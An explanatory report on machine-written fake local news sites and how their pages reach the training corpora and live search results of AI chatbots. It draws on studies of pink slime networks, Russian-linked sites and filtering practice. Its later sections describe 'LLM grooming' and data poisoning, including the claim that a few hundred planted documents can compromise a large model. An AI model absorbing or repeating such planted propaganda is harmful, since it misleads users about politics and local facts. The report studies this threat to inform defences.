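# Fake local news sites written by machines, and what they do to the training data of future AI models

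## What fake local news sites are and how a web page becomes training data

A fake local news site is a website that presents itself as a local news outlet but has no real local newsroom and hides who runs it or why. People set up such sites to earn advertising money, repair a client's reputation, or help a candidate or a government, and did so for years before AI could write the articles. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that comes largely from the open web. A later model can therefore learn from an article on a fake local news site. Machine-written or deceptive pages that pass for genuine reporting are a form of contamination in the corpus. Researchers call it poisoning when somebody plants such pages on purpose to change how a model behaves.

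In the first months of 2026, a site called the South Florida Standard published an article that linked deaths at state mental hospitals to systemic neglect. The site's reporters were fictional, as was its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The reporters' bylines appeared on three stories a day, weekends included. According to The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’ in South Florida* (2026), the operator took articles from real news outlets, ran them through AI and republished them under invented names with invented portraits.

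The operator was Drew Chapin, whose Philadelphia firm helps clients push unwelcome search results down the page. Chapin called the site an experiment and said he had set up 17 such sites, with a total of more than 3,500 pages and about 44,000 visitors. While a reporter watched, he had an AI assistant build a new one in 15 minutes, with a masthead, staff biographies and articles. The domain name costs about ten dollars.

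Chapin said the experiment did not work very well, because search engines could tell his sites from the New York Times. That does not show what happens in training. Peter Schorsch publishes Florida Politics, the website that much of the Standard's copy seems to have come from. He fears that the next models will learn from such sites, and he told The Florida Trib that the models' answers on political news would be "a copy of a copy of a copy of a fax".

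### Pink slime, AI content farms and fake local news

Before AI took over the writing, journalists already used the term "pink slime", after a cheap meat by-product used as filler in processed food, for mass-produced, often partisan articles published under the names of seemingly local outlets. The term goes back to Journatic, a company whose faked bylines and quotations caused a scandal in 2012. Seven years later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism connected hundreds of local-looking sites to Journatic's founder, Brian Timpone. They reported in CJR's *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019) that one group of these sites published more than 15,000 different stories in two weeks, and only about a hundred carried a human reporter's byline. The rest were press releases or came from automated services, many of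 which turned public data such as census figures and petrol prices into short items. Pieces quoting Republican officials appeared among these stories.

Democrats' allies have used the same method. In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* listed sites with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times. The sites mixed attacks on Republican candidates with items about local sports teams and attractions.

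"AI content farm" is a newer term from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, a site qualifies if AI wrote a significant share of its content, it does not disclose this, and its layout leads readers to think people wrote the articles. O'Connor (2024), writing for NewsGuard in *Watch Out*, gave an earlier version of the test that also required strong evidence that nobody properly supervises the output, such as a chatbot's error message left in an article. Neither version requires a site to pose as local news, and some of O'Connor's examples, such as iBusiness Day and Daily Time Update, are not tied to any town.

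The South Florida Standard fits all three terms. The Timpone sites of 2019 were pink slime but not AI content farms, because their automation predates the kind of AI writing that NewsGuard looks for. The California Courier offers "statewide and local news" and has writers, none of whom answered reporters' questions about its origins. Its website gives no information about its owners, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026), although its Facebook page names transparency as its mission. That makes it a candidate for the fake local news label, whether or not AI writes any of its articles.

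Some local news sites made with AI tools are open about who runs them and why. The AI company Nota launched 11 sites for counties that lacked coverage and announced them in a press release. Two part-time editors made the articles with the company's tools. Because Nota disclosed its role and the sites' purpose, Nota News falls outside the definition of a fake local news site. However, the journalism institute Poynter found more than 70 stories containing local journalists' work without attribution, according to a passage quoted by the blog Franklin Matters. Hoodline is harder to classify. It covers 25 American cities with AI-written articles under the names of people who do not exist, as Miami New Times reported. Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using ‘AI’ To Quietly Create Fake Journalists* criticizes the company for not *adequately* informing its readers. Any count of fake local news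 sites therefore depends on how much disclosure the counter considers enough.

### From the page to the model

A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds there, could have copied the Standard's hospital article while the site was still up. The best-documented crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit whose free archive of web pages supplies most open training corpora. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla report that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer, describes the process as it stood in 2023. The crawler worked from a list of about 25 billion addresses and fetched three to five billion of them each month, giving preference to domains that many others link to. It never copied a whole domain, so it might have saved the hospital article without the rest of the Standard's output,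 or missed the site altogether.

Common Crawl stores the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, along with some metadata. It also publishes a version that contains only the extracted plain text. Most images are left out, so Delgado's portrait would be lost. The plain text keeps the headline, the byline and paragraphs that read like news, but not the evidence that exposed the site. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor who examined the Standard for The Florida Trib, tied it to sister sites in Charleston and San Francisco through their shared source code. The Tow Center's researchers had linked the Timpone sites through common servers and analytics accounts, which the plain text also omits.

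A text's provenance is information about who published it, when, and how they made it. The archive keeps some of this information, such as the web address, but what it keeps can be false. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* reports that the political group One Nation registered the domain of its Alaska Navigator in March 2026, yet the site carried an article dated January. Somebody had added the article with a tool that generates dummy content.

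Taking a site offline does not remove its pages from earlier crawls. The Standard went offline after The Florida Trib began asking questions, but according to Baack, developers typically combine the latest crawl with older ones, often going back years. One of Chapin's sites had been running since 2023, so crawlers had many chances to copy it.

Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, using automatic steps to decide which crawled pages enter the corpus. One common step uses a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble examples its makers chose as good text. Another is deduplication, which removes pages that are identical or nearly identical to others. Deduplication is meant for cases like the Timpone network, whose 15,000 stories appeared more than 50,000 times across its sites. Articles rewritten by AI are harder to detect as duplicates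 because the comparison relies on wording, which the rewriting changes. Most developers in Baack's survey used a ready-made filtered version of Common Crawl, such as Google's C4, instead of doing any of this filtering themselves. A page that gets through the filters for one such version can therefore end up in the corpora of many models.

Developers then mix the filtered web text with smaller collections that they consider better, such as Wikipedia, and decide how much of each to use. They measure the amounts in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Web text from Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Baack reviewed 47 text models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered version of Common Crawl. The shares are harder to know for newer commercial models.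 OpenAI gave no information about the training data of GPT-4, and Meta gave none for Llama 2.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. For each token *x*ₜ the error is −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The error is small if that probability was high and large if it was low. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total error. A sentence about hospital deaths enters that total in the same way whether an investigative reporter wrote it or a program paraphrased it, because the formula has no term for truth. To make a deceptive page count for less at this stage, the developer has to act beforehand, through the filters or the mix. After training, the model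 contains no list of sources, only weights that each page has shifted very slightly.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Later training, usually called fine-tuning, turns it into an assistant. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. This can remove errors that the raters notice. But few raters are likely to know how a county commissioner in southern Illinois voted on a drainage contract, so fine-tuning probably leaves most of what the model learned about local facts in pretraining unchanged.

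### What a model has learned and what it looks up

A chatbot can also repeat claims from a fake local news site even if its model learned nothing from that site. Many chatbots now use live search, which means they read web pages while answering and summarise what they find. Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and NPR could not establish who runs it.

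ChatGPT could have given that answer even if no page of the Beacon had ever entered a training corpus, because its search retrieved the text directly. Search and training differ in ways that matter for any remedy. Live search can pick up a page soon after it goes online and usually shows a link, so the user can check the source and decide not to trust it. The page's influence ends when the site disappears or the search company ranks it lower. Huo noted that Google's products avoided promoting the same group of sites. Text used in training takes months or more to affect a model's answers. The model then repeats the content without a link, in the same style as its other answers, and the effect lasts after the site has gone, until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

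### Why local subjects are exposed

The Beacon's 16 promotional stories would make up less than 0.2% of the pages about a politician in a corpus that held 10,000 others, but 80% in a corpus that held only four others. A subject with so little reliable text that a few pages can dominate it is called a data void. School boards, county commissions and town councils fit this description better than a congressional candidate with a record in the state legislature, because often the only people who ever wrote about them regularly worked for the local paper.

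The United States had nearly 9,000 newspapers in 2004 and has around 5,400 now, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), which presents the annual count by Northwestern University's Medill School of journalism. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, and the number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238, the largest one-year increase in records going back at least five years. In the previous year's count, reported in PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025), another 1,524 counties had only one source.

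A 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, across five counties, now has essentially no local journalism in a year of statewide elections. The nearest regional daily has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. About 300 new outlets, mostly digital, have opened across the country in five years, but more have closed.

The Tow Center's researchers wrote in CJR that the loss of local journalism creates an "information vacuum" that helps influence campaigns succeed. They were writing about human readers, but a training corpus can contain even less local reporting than people can find, because some of what is published never gets in. Baack found that a growing number of sites, including the New York Times, block Common Crawl's crawler. The operator of a fake local news site who wants it to be found has no reason to block the crawler.

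Sites that look local do not always cover local subjects. Sadeghi (2024) of NewsGuard described how John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff, created a network of fake American local outlets that spread Russian disinformation. An invented event creates a data void, since at first only the people who made it up have written about it. Vescera (2026) reported in *Inside a Surrey 'local news' site run by AI* that Surrey Speak, an AI-run site in British Columbia, published false information about a local subject, the Vancouver politician William Azaroff. Fewer pages exist to counter a false one about a local politician than about a prime minister.

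Local subjects may also be protected to some extent because so few pages cover them. Twenty pages about a county board, in a corpus of billions, may be too few for a model to learn anything from them, true or false. A chatbot asked about the board will then reply that it has no information, guess, or search the web and find the same twenty pages.

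## What studies of fake local news networks have found

Researchers know most about the American networks connected to Brian Timpone, because outsiders can trace the sites' shared servers and collect their published feeds. For Russian-linked and commercial sites, researchers have better evidence about who runs them and how many there are than about what their articles contain.

### Partisan networks built on templates

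In October 2019 the Lansing State Journal reported that a company called Metric Media had set up about three dozen local-looking sites in Michigan. Other newspapers found more, bringing the total to about 200. Researchers at the Tow Center then searched for connected sites under other names by tracing servers and analytics accounts, which unrelated publishers rarely share. They found at least 450 sites in 21 networks under five companies, CJR reported, all on about 25 IP addresses, the numbers that identify servers. Metric Media's Maryland sites, created in 2019, used the same monitoring-service code as a group of legal news sites, the oldest of which dates from 2004.

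This method works only if the operator reuses servers and accounts. It would miss an operator who paid for separate hosting for every site, so its counts are minimums.

By August 2020 the number of sites had passed 1,200, according to CJR's *As election looms, a network of mysterious ‘pink slime’ local news outlets* (2020). More than 700 of them had gone online that year. Metric Media now had over 960, with sites in every state except Illinois, where a related company already ran its own. Many of the names combine a compass point, a place and a word for a newspaper, such as SW Oklahoma News and NE Ohio Times.

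Software produced more than 90% of the stories, either from public datasets or by reworking articles from real outlets. For the simplest stories, a program keeps the same wording and changes the place name and the figure. The remaining stories had real bylines and often leaned conservative. People wrote under 1% of the stories in the Tow Center's 2019 sample, but that sample covered two weeks and only the newest sites.

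The networks had political customers. In 2015 and 2016, Liberty Principles, a conservative political committee in Illinois, paid one of Timpone's companies more than $300,000 for newspaper advertising. In state records, that sum is divided among 20 candidates' campaigns.

The largest collection of these articles is *NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024). Horne and Gruppi started with 1,203 outlets from the Tow Center's lists and found 1,093 working RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a site's new articles. From March 2021 to early January 2024, their program checked every feed twice a day and saved the full text of anything new. It collected 7,910,965 articles, 88% of them from Metric Media. Horne and Gruppi are confident that they have nearly everything these sites published in that time.

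To find signs of automation, they compared the collection with 2.2 million articles from 313 local outlets that they had vetted as real. The pink slime outlets all published nearly the same number of articles, as one would expect if a central program fed them, while the number varied widely among real outlets. Pink slime articles averaged 134 words, against 517 at the real outlets. They also came out in bursts, ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 a day in the first two years, while the real outlets together published a fairly steady 1,500 to 3,500.

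Dividing the totals by the number of outlets gives roughly 7,000 articles per outlet in both groups over nearly three years. A Metric Media site would therefore have looked about as productive as a real local newspaper to a reader or a crawler, although its articles were a quarter as long. Little of this output can have come from ChatGPT or its rivals, at least at first, because Horne and Gruppi began collecting articles 21 months before ChatGPT's release.

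The partisan material is concentrated in the small share of stories written by people. According to Horne and Gruppi's summary of an earlier study, Royal and Napoli examined 999 of the outlets in the weeks after the 2020 presidential election and found that 76% of the stories with human authors were about election fraud. The median author had published in nine states, which suggests that many were not reporting locally.

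Cordeiro, in *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, studied a much smaller sample of Metric Media's output, about 7,500 feed entries from more than 1,000 sites. A program scored the tone of each summary by its words and rated 62% neutral, 27% positive and 11% negative. Another program grouped the entries into five themes, which Cordeiro labelled demographic change, religion and culture, civic governance and crime, economy and business, and education.

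Cordeiro interprets these themes as a centrally directed conservative agenda. The grouping alone cannot support that, because almost any local newspaper covers schools, crime and business, and Cordeiro did not run the same analysis on real ones. A story with a neutral tone can also favour one side through its choice of facts. The evidence for a conservative agenda comes from the human-written stories and the payments. Cordeiro's sample is also small, at about seven entries per site, and contains summaries rather than full articles.

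Cordeiro collected 7,510 Facebook posts by the network's pages and found that a typical post got a handful of likes and perhaps one or two shares. Posting rose sharply before the 2020 and 2022 elections. Cordeiro had no data on paid promotion, which could have brought some posts a larger audience.

Researchers have studied networks aligned with the Democrats less closely. The group that Axios described in October 2022 had 51 sites, less than a twentieth of the number connected to Timpone. Before the 2026 midterms, Huo reported on another group of 37 sites, which mostly promoted Democrats. NewsGuard also tracks Courier Newsroom, The American Independent and States Newsroom as left-leaning pink slime. Some of these have their own reporters, so they do not fit this report's definition of a fake local news site, even where they tell readers little about their backers.

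### Sites linked to Russia

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now lives in Moscow, had a network of 167 sites when NewsGuard exposed it in 2024. Only 64 of them posed as local outlets, with names like The Boston Times and The Miami Chronicle, according to NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024). Other accounts miss this distinction, including an Axios article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which describes all 167 as posing as local news.

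NewsGuard called Dougan's network the first apparent combination of pink slime, artificial intelligence and Russian disinformation. Metric Media's sites mostly publish petrol prices and census figures, along with some partisan articles, while Dougan's existed to circulate false stories that served Russian interests before the American elections. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how much harm each network's text could do in a training corpus, since 64 sites with invented news may do more than several hundred with petrol prices.

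By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had linked 358 AI content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that makes its sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe. These were about 12% of the AI content farms on its list. NewsGuard does not say in its announcement how many of them are Dougan's sites, so the 358 cannot be compared with the count of his sites to measure growth.

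### Commercial sites and converted newspapers

The figures for the network behind the South Florida Standard come from its operator, Drew Chapin. He would not give The Florida Trib a full list of the 17 sites, so outsiders cannot check the figures. If they are right, the average site had about 200 pages and 2,600 visitors. Independent evidence covers only three of the sites, the Standard, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor, was "99% confident" that one operator ran all three. Not all 17 sites posed as local news. The Download covered technology, and another site claimed to be a medical journal based in Hawaii.

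At least nine of the "reporters" on those three sites had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The Standard's administrators said that AI had generated the names at random and that any resemblance was a coincidence. A coincidence is hard to believe in the Download's case, because at times in 2023 every reporter on its homepage shared a name with someone convicted of fraud, and one of those names was Chapin's. Chapin pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021 and has advised other people with convictions to "bury" old search results under new material.

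A fake byline of this kind could affect a language model even if nobody reads the article. Little text exists about most private individuals. If the training data contains one court report about a man and 50 articles that name him as a motoring journalist, a model could learn to connect his name with cars. No study has tested this on Chapin's sites, and he does not discuss his clients.

Other commercial sites rewrite real local stories. *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes a network called Prism News that does this with AI in northern Michigan, covering subjects as small as one family's chicken farm. Hoodline works similarly. Miami New Times' *Robo-Reporting* reports that after Miami New Times broke the news of an inquiry into a deadly police raid, Hoodline published its own version under one of its invented bylines.

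Rewriting stories without local knowledge leads to mistakes that a local reporter would be unlikely to make. London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield that was to become flats for older people. Enfield is a borough of north London, but the story seems to have come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, and to be about Enfield, Connecticut. Tameez (2026) noted in *A group of AI-generated local news websites* that other sites in the group had also confused British and American places.

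Some operators take over the website of a real newspaper instead of inventing one. For *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) spent months following four sites that once had ties to local papers: the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times, the South Philly Review and centraljersey.com. Deck (2026), in a summary under the same title, quotes the investigation's finding that at least three journalists had stories on their centraljersey.com author pages that they had not written.

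Brown Brothers Media did something similar on a larger scale, and not only with local titles. According to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, the company bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written articles, invented writers and plagiarism. It says its sites get 50 million page views a month, which, if true, gives them a far larger audience than any other sites described here.

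Converted newspapers are harder to keep out of training data than new sites. A cautious developer could exclude the South Florida Standard simply because its domain was new. The Northeast Times has an archive of real reporting, and other websites link to it, which makes Common Crawl's crawler more likely to visit. Blocking the whole domain would remove the real articles along with the fake ones. To keep the real ones, a developer would need to know when the site changed hands.

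### Measurements across many sites

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, made one of the first attempts to measure machine-written news across the web. They trained a detector on human-written news and articles from 19 language models, then applied it to 15.46 million articles published by 3,074 news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Other researchers had classed 1,059 of the sites as unreliable. On these sites, the share of articles the detector classified as machine-written rose from 0.39% to 2.22%. On the 2,015 mainstream sites, it rose from 0.88% to 1.39%. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose markedly on unreliable sites and small mainstream sites, but not on large mainstream ones.

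The rise in the share of articles flagged as machine-written is better evidence than the size of that share. Hanley and Durumeric report the detector's accuracy at a setting where it wrongly flags 1% of human-written test articles, and most of the shares they measured are also about 1%, so many of the flagged articles could be errors. But a steady error rate would affect every month equally and could not by itself produce a fivefold rise.

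The study is now mainly of historical interest. It ended five months after ChatGPT's release and did not look at local sites as a group. The detector would also have struggled with Metric Media, because it was trained only on texts of at least 1,000 characters (about 140 words), and the average article in NELA-PS is shorter.

NewsGuard counts sites instead of articles. Its first count, in May 2023, found 49 sites in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Within weeks the figure was 125, MediaPost reported. It stood at 1,121 in November 2024 and 3,006 on 17 March 2026, when NewsGuard last updated its tracker. NewsGuard was then finding 300 to 500 new sites a month. At that rate, the total would now, in December 2026, be roughly 5,500 to 7,500.

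Part of the growth may come from better detection. At first NewsGuard relied heavily on slips such as leftover error messages, which operators can easily learn to remove. It now uses AI-detection software from Pangram Labs to find candidates, and its analysts check the results. Meanwhile, its criteria have become less clear. The March announcement does not require evidence that nobody properly supervises the site, but the tracker, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues describe in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, still does. A site with one diligent editor could therefore count as an AI content farm under the announcement's criteria but not the tracker's.

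Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported that an investigator had identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's latest total for 16 languages. The two lists may use different definitions, but a gap that large suggests that NewsGuard's analysts have found only a small part of what exists.

NewsGuard's published figures include 358 sites tied to Storm-1516 that pose as local papers, but they do not show how many other AI content farms do the same. NewsGuard says typical AI content farms have generic names like Times Business News.

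### The claim that fake local sites outnumber newspapers

In June 2024 NewsGuard announced that fake local news sites, known as pink slime sites, outnumbered "real local newspaper sites" in the United States. It had counted 1,265 pink slime sites and compared them with 1,213 newspapers. NewsGuard said the odds were now "better than 50-50" that a website claiming to cover local news was fake. Journalists still repeat the figure, usually in articles about AI.

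The count of 1,213 newspapers included only dailies, but most American newspapers are weeklies. The country still has around 5,400 newspapers of all kinds in 2026, after two more years of closures, and 1,265 fake sites would make up about 19% of the combined total. Counting the real digital outlets, radio stations and television stations that also cover local news would lower the share further. A reader's odds of coming across a fake site also depend on traffic, and Kevin DeLuca, a Yale political scientist who has studied pink slime, told The Florida Trib that such sites do not get much.

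The figure is also a poor measure of what AI has done. NewsGuard had already counted 1,202 pink slime sites in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, according to its report *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022). There were 1,230 dailies at the time. The number of fake sites rose by only 63 over the next year and a half. Dougan's 64 imitation local papers could account for the whole increase, and without them the total would have been 1,201, still below the number of dailies. NewsGuard said the tipping point came when it identified his network. The count hardly moved afterwards, reaching 1,268 in a later version of NewsGuard's tracker quoted in beSpacific's *Fake Local News Sites Tracker*.

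Most of the 1,265 sites probably used an older kind of automation. Horne and Gruppi found 1,072 of the Timpone-linked outlets still online in January 2024. If NewsGuard counted all of them, they made up about 85% of its total. The rest included Dougan's sites, as well as Courier Newsroom, States Newsroom and other outlets where people write the articles. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) fairly described the list as sites that had hidden political funding or deliberately posed as local news for political purposes, criteria that don't depend on how the articles are written.

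Other reports changed the claim when repeating it. AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024) left out the word "daily" and opened by saying that hundreds of sites, many of them "powered by artificial intelligence", had appeared in recent months. It also included all 167 of Dougan's sites in the 1,265, but acknowledged that partisan sites have typically relied on "armies of writers". *Media on Media*, a blog post from Fordham University's Schwartz Center, called the 1,213 dailies "legitimate local news sites" and said AI had helped drive a recent surge of hundreds of fake ones. NewsGuard added to the confusion in November 2024, when O'Connor put the 50-50 claim directly after the count of 1,121 AI-generated sites, which comes from a different list with different criteria.

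Stated carefully, the claim is that in 2024 the United States had slightly more partisan or state-backed sites posing as independent local news than daily newspapers, and that most of those sites were older than ChatGPT. There is no reliable national count of AI-written fake local news sites. The number could be lower than 1,265 or, if the French figure is any guide, much higher.

### Volume, duplication, accuracy and lifespan

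The amount of text matters more to a training corpus than the number of sites. Multiplying the number of articles in NELA-PS by their average length gives a little over a billion words, or perhaps 1.4 billion tokens. The 313 real local outlets that Horne and Gruppi used for comparison produced about the same amount in nearly the same period. Even if filtering removed nothing, the network's entire output would make up about 0.014% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. That is far too little to affect a model's general knowledge of English or American politics, but it could be a large part of what the corpus contains about a small town in Oklahoma.

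AI content farms could produce far more articles. NewsGuard says they tend to publish dozens a day. By a rough calculation, if each of the 3,006 sites published 24 a day, together they would match the 7.9 million articles in NELA-PS in under four months. Most of the content farms' articles would not be about local matters.

Much of the text on the older networks is repeated. The Tow Center's researchers found one automated story on more than 850 domains, with different stock photographs. In their two-week sample from 2019, each story appeared more than three times on average. At that ratio, a developer who removed the copies would cut NELA-PS from a billion words to about 300 million.

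Horne and Gruppi measured copying more systematically. They represented each article by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other articles, and counted two articles as copies if their similarity was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pink slime outlets mostly copied one another, but in three periods of about five months each, they also copied 36,063 articles from real local outlets and 12,447 from the Associated Press. A corpus that includes the network therefore contains some real local reporting under the names of fake outlets. If a developer removes duplicates by keeping one copy at random, the remaining copy may be the one from the fake site.

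The AI-written sites also copy articles, but they reword them, so deduplication can miss the copies. A single report by a real journalist can then appear in a corpus as several seemingly independent accounts.

None of these studies checked a random sample of articles for accuracy, so the share that is false is unknown. The cases suggest that it varies greatly with the type of operator. Template stories take their figures from official data and are probably mostly correct. Cordeiro notes that many articles on such sites may be factually accurate or only subtly slanted, which makes fact-checking a weak defence against them. A developer who removed every false statement from a training corpus would still keep most of Metric Media's output.

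Rewritten stories can introduce errors about location and authorship. If the Enfield article never mentions Connecticut, a model can't determine from the text that the school is not in London. The journalists whose names appeared on centraljersey.com could be linked to work they never did.

Invented stories are the most harmful kind, and they sometimes spread beyond the site that published them. According to NewsGuard, an AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large social media accounts then spread it in the United States. By then a crawler could have collected the story from several places, including some that look nothing like a content farm.

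The longer a site stays online, the more crawls can include it. When Horne and Gruppi checked in January 2024, 98% of the template-network outlets in their dataset still existed, more than four years after the Tow Center first exposed the network. These outlets shared only 16 IP addresses. Some had stopped publishing, but crawlers could still copy their pages.

Commercial sites seem to be easier to shut down. The South Florida Standard lasted only a few months. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing, perhaps only temporarily, less than two weeks after the first article about it appeared. But both had attracted a journalist's attention, and sites that nobody investigates may last much longer, as the San Francisco Download did.

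Chapin's site also shows that the content at a web address can change. The Standard's domain now sends visitors to The Florida Trib's investigation of it, according to Payne (2026), in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*. The Internet Archive still holds earlier versions of the site. A developer who looks up the address today to check an article from an old crawl will find the investigation, which helps. But a developer may see no reason to check an article from the Northeast Times, because the name suggests a real newspaper.

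## Three views of how much these sites matter for future models

Studies of fake local news networks examine the websites but not their effect on AI models trained on the articles. People disagree about that effect, and most who have written about it were mainly discussing Russian propaganda, machine-written text in general, or the dispute between publishers and AI companies over payment. Some think that contamination has begun and will be hard to undo. Others expect the effect to be small. A third group worries less about what fake sites add to the training data than about the real reporting that is disappearing from it.

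### Contamination has begun and is hard to undo

The term "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit that works against disinformation. It means placing propaganda online so that models will learn from it and repeat it. The report's example is the Pravda network, 97 sites that copy and machine-translate material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Most of these sites target a country, a language or a political leader. They do not pose as town newspapers, so the report's argument applies to fake local news only by analogy.

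The researchers inferred the network's purpose from how badly it served human readers. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, yet it published 3,474 articles in two days the following month. The researchers reasoned that an operator who tolerates so few readers probably wants crawlers to find the text. They also considered two other motives: flooding the web so that other sites quote the material, and repeating a claim in many places so that people come to believe it. They acknowledged that outsiders do not know whether developers remove such duplicated text before training, so their evidence does not show whether the operators succeed.

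The term soon took on a wider meaning. In March 2025, NewsGuard published its own report on the Pravda network and accused the network of trying to "groom" AI platforms. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes a NewsGuard passage about chatbots' "retrieved data", which points to live search rather than training. According to Seed Daily, NewsGuard also wrote that 3.6 million propaganda articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". That number matches the American Sunlight Project's estimate of the network's yearly output, which the Project extrapolated from ten sites, each observed for 48 hours in early 2025. The estimate covers only what the network publishes, so it can't show how much any model has absorbed.

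The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in April 2026. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* has four premises:

1. Common Crawl's archive already contains propaganda pages.
2. An older Meta model can reproduce some propaganda almost word for word, so some of it gets past developers' filters.
3. A few hundred planted documents can compromise even a large model. Here the DFRLab relies on research by Anthropic and others.
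4. A developer can block a bad website from live search, but the only way to remove what a model has learned from it is to train the model again from the start, at great expense.

The DFRLab concludes that the damage has already begun, and that a successful operation compromises a model permanently, with little chance that anyone will notice.

Blocking the propagandists' own websites may not keep their material out of training data, because other sites pick it up. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on Wikipedia to Pravda sites, most of them on Russian and Ukrainian pages. Developers favour Wikipedia as training text.

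In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi argues that these pages can matter even if they are a small share of the training data. A model learns associations between words, he says, so thousands of pages with the same message can slant its phrasing even if it never states a falsehood outright. Brandizzi worked on Teuken, an open multilingual model, so at least one person who builds open models takes the danger seriously. But his example supposes that 0.1% of the training data carries the message, and the highest rate he found in the filtered corpus he checked was about a thirtieth of that, or 30 documents per million.

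"Permanently" is also too strong. Developers replace their models regularly, and what a model has wrongly learned goes with it unless the next model learns from the same pages. The condition of the archive therefore matters more than that of any one model. The DFRLab itself says developers can protect themselves by auditing and filtering the archive before training. It worries most about smaller companies and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they are less likely to do this.

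NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this argument. It began offering its data to AI developers in February 2023 (NewsGuard, 2023), two years before its report on Pravda. Under the slogan *Detox Your AI*, it now sells them ratings of 35,000 sources and a database of false claims, for use in training and live search. In June 2026 it launched its own chatbot for $6 a month, promising customers that sites secretly funded by activists and "posing as local news" will not affect the answers. Gordon Crovitz, its co-chief executive, told CNN that the leading models' susceptibility to foreign disinformation was one reason the company "saw an opening in the market" (Stelter, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*). This commercial interest doesn't make NewsGuard's findings wrong, but it is a good reason to want others to replicate them.

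### The effect will be small

No single author makes the whole opposing case. Its premises are that the pages are a tiny share of any corpus, that developers filter out much of the bad text, and that chatbots' false answers mostly have another cause.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) support the first two in *Position*. They point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. At that rate of growth, any fixed amount of fake news soon becomes a much smaller share of the training data. The Timpone-linked networks' roughly 1.4 billion tokens would be 0.1% of the first corpus and less than 0.01% of the second. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that filters are getting better, and cite the builders of open corpora such as FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

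Model collapse is the predicted deterioration of models as they train on the output of earlier models. Some researchers think the most alarming forecasts unrealistically assume that developers throw away all existing text after each model and train the next one only on the last one's output. In practice, human writing stays available and machine writing accumulates beside it. Theorists still disagree about how much machine-written text is safe. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives a proof that models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

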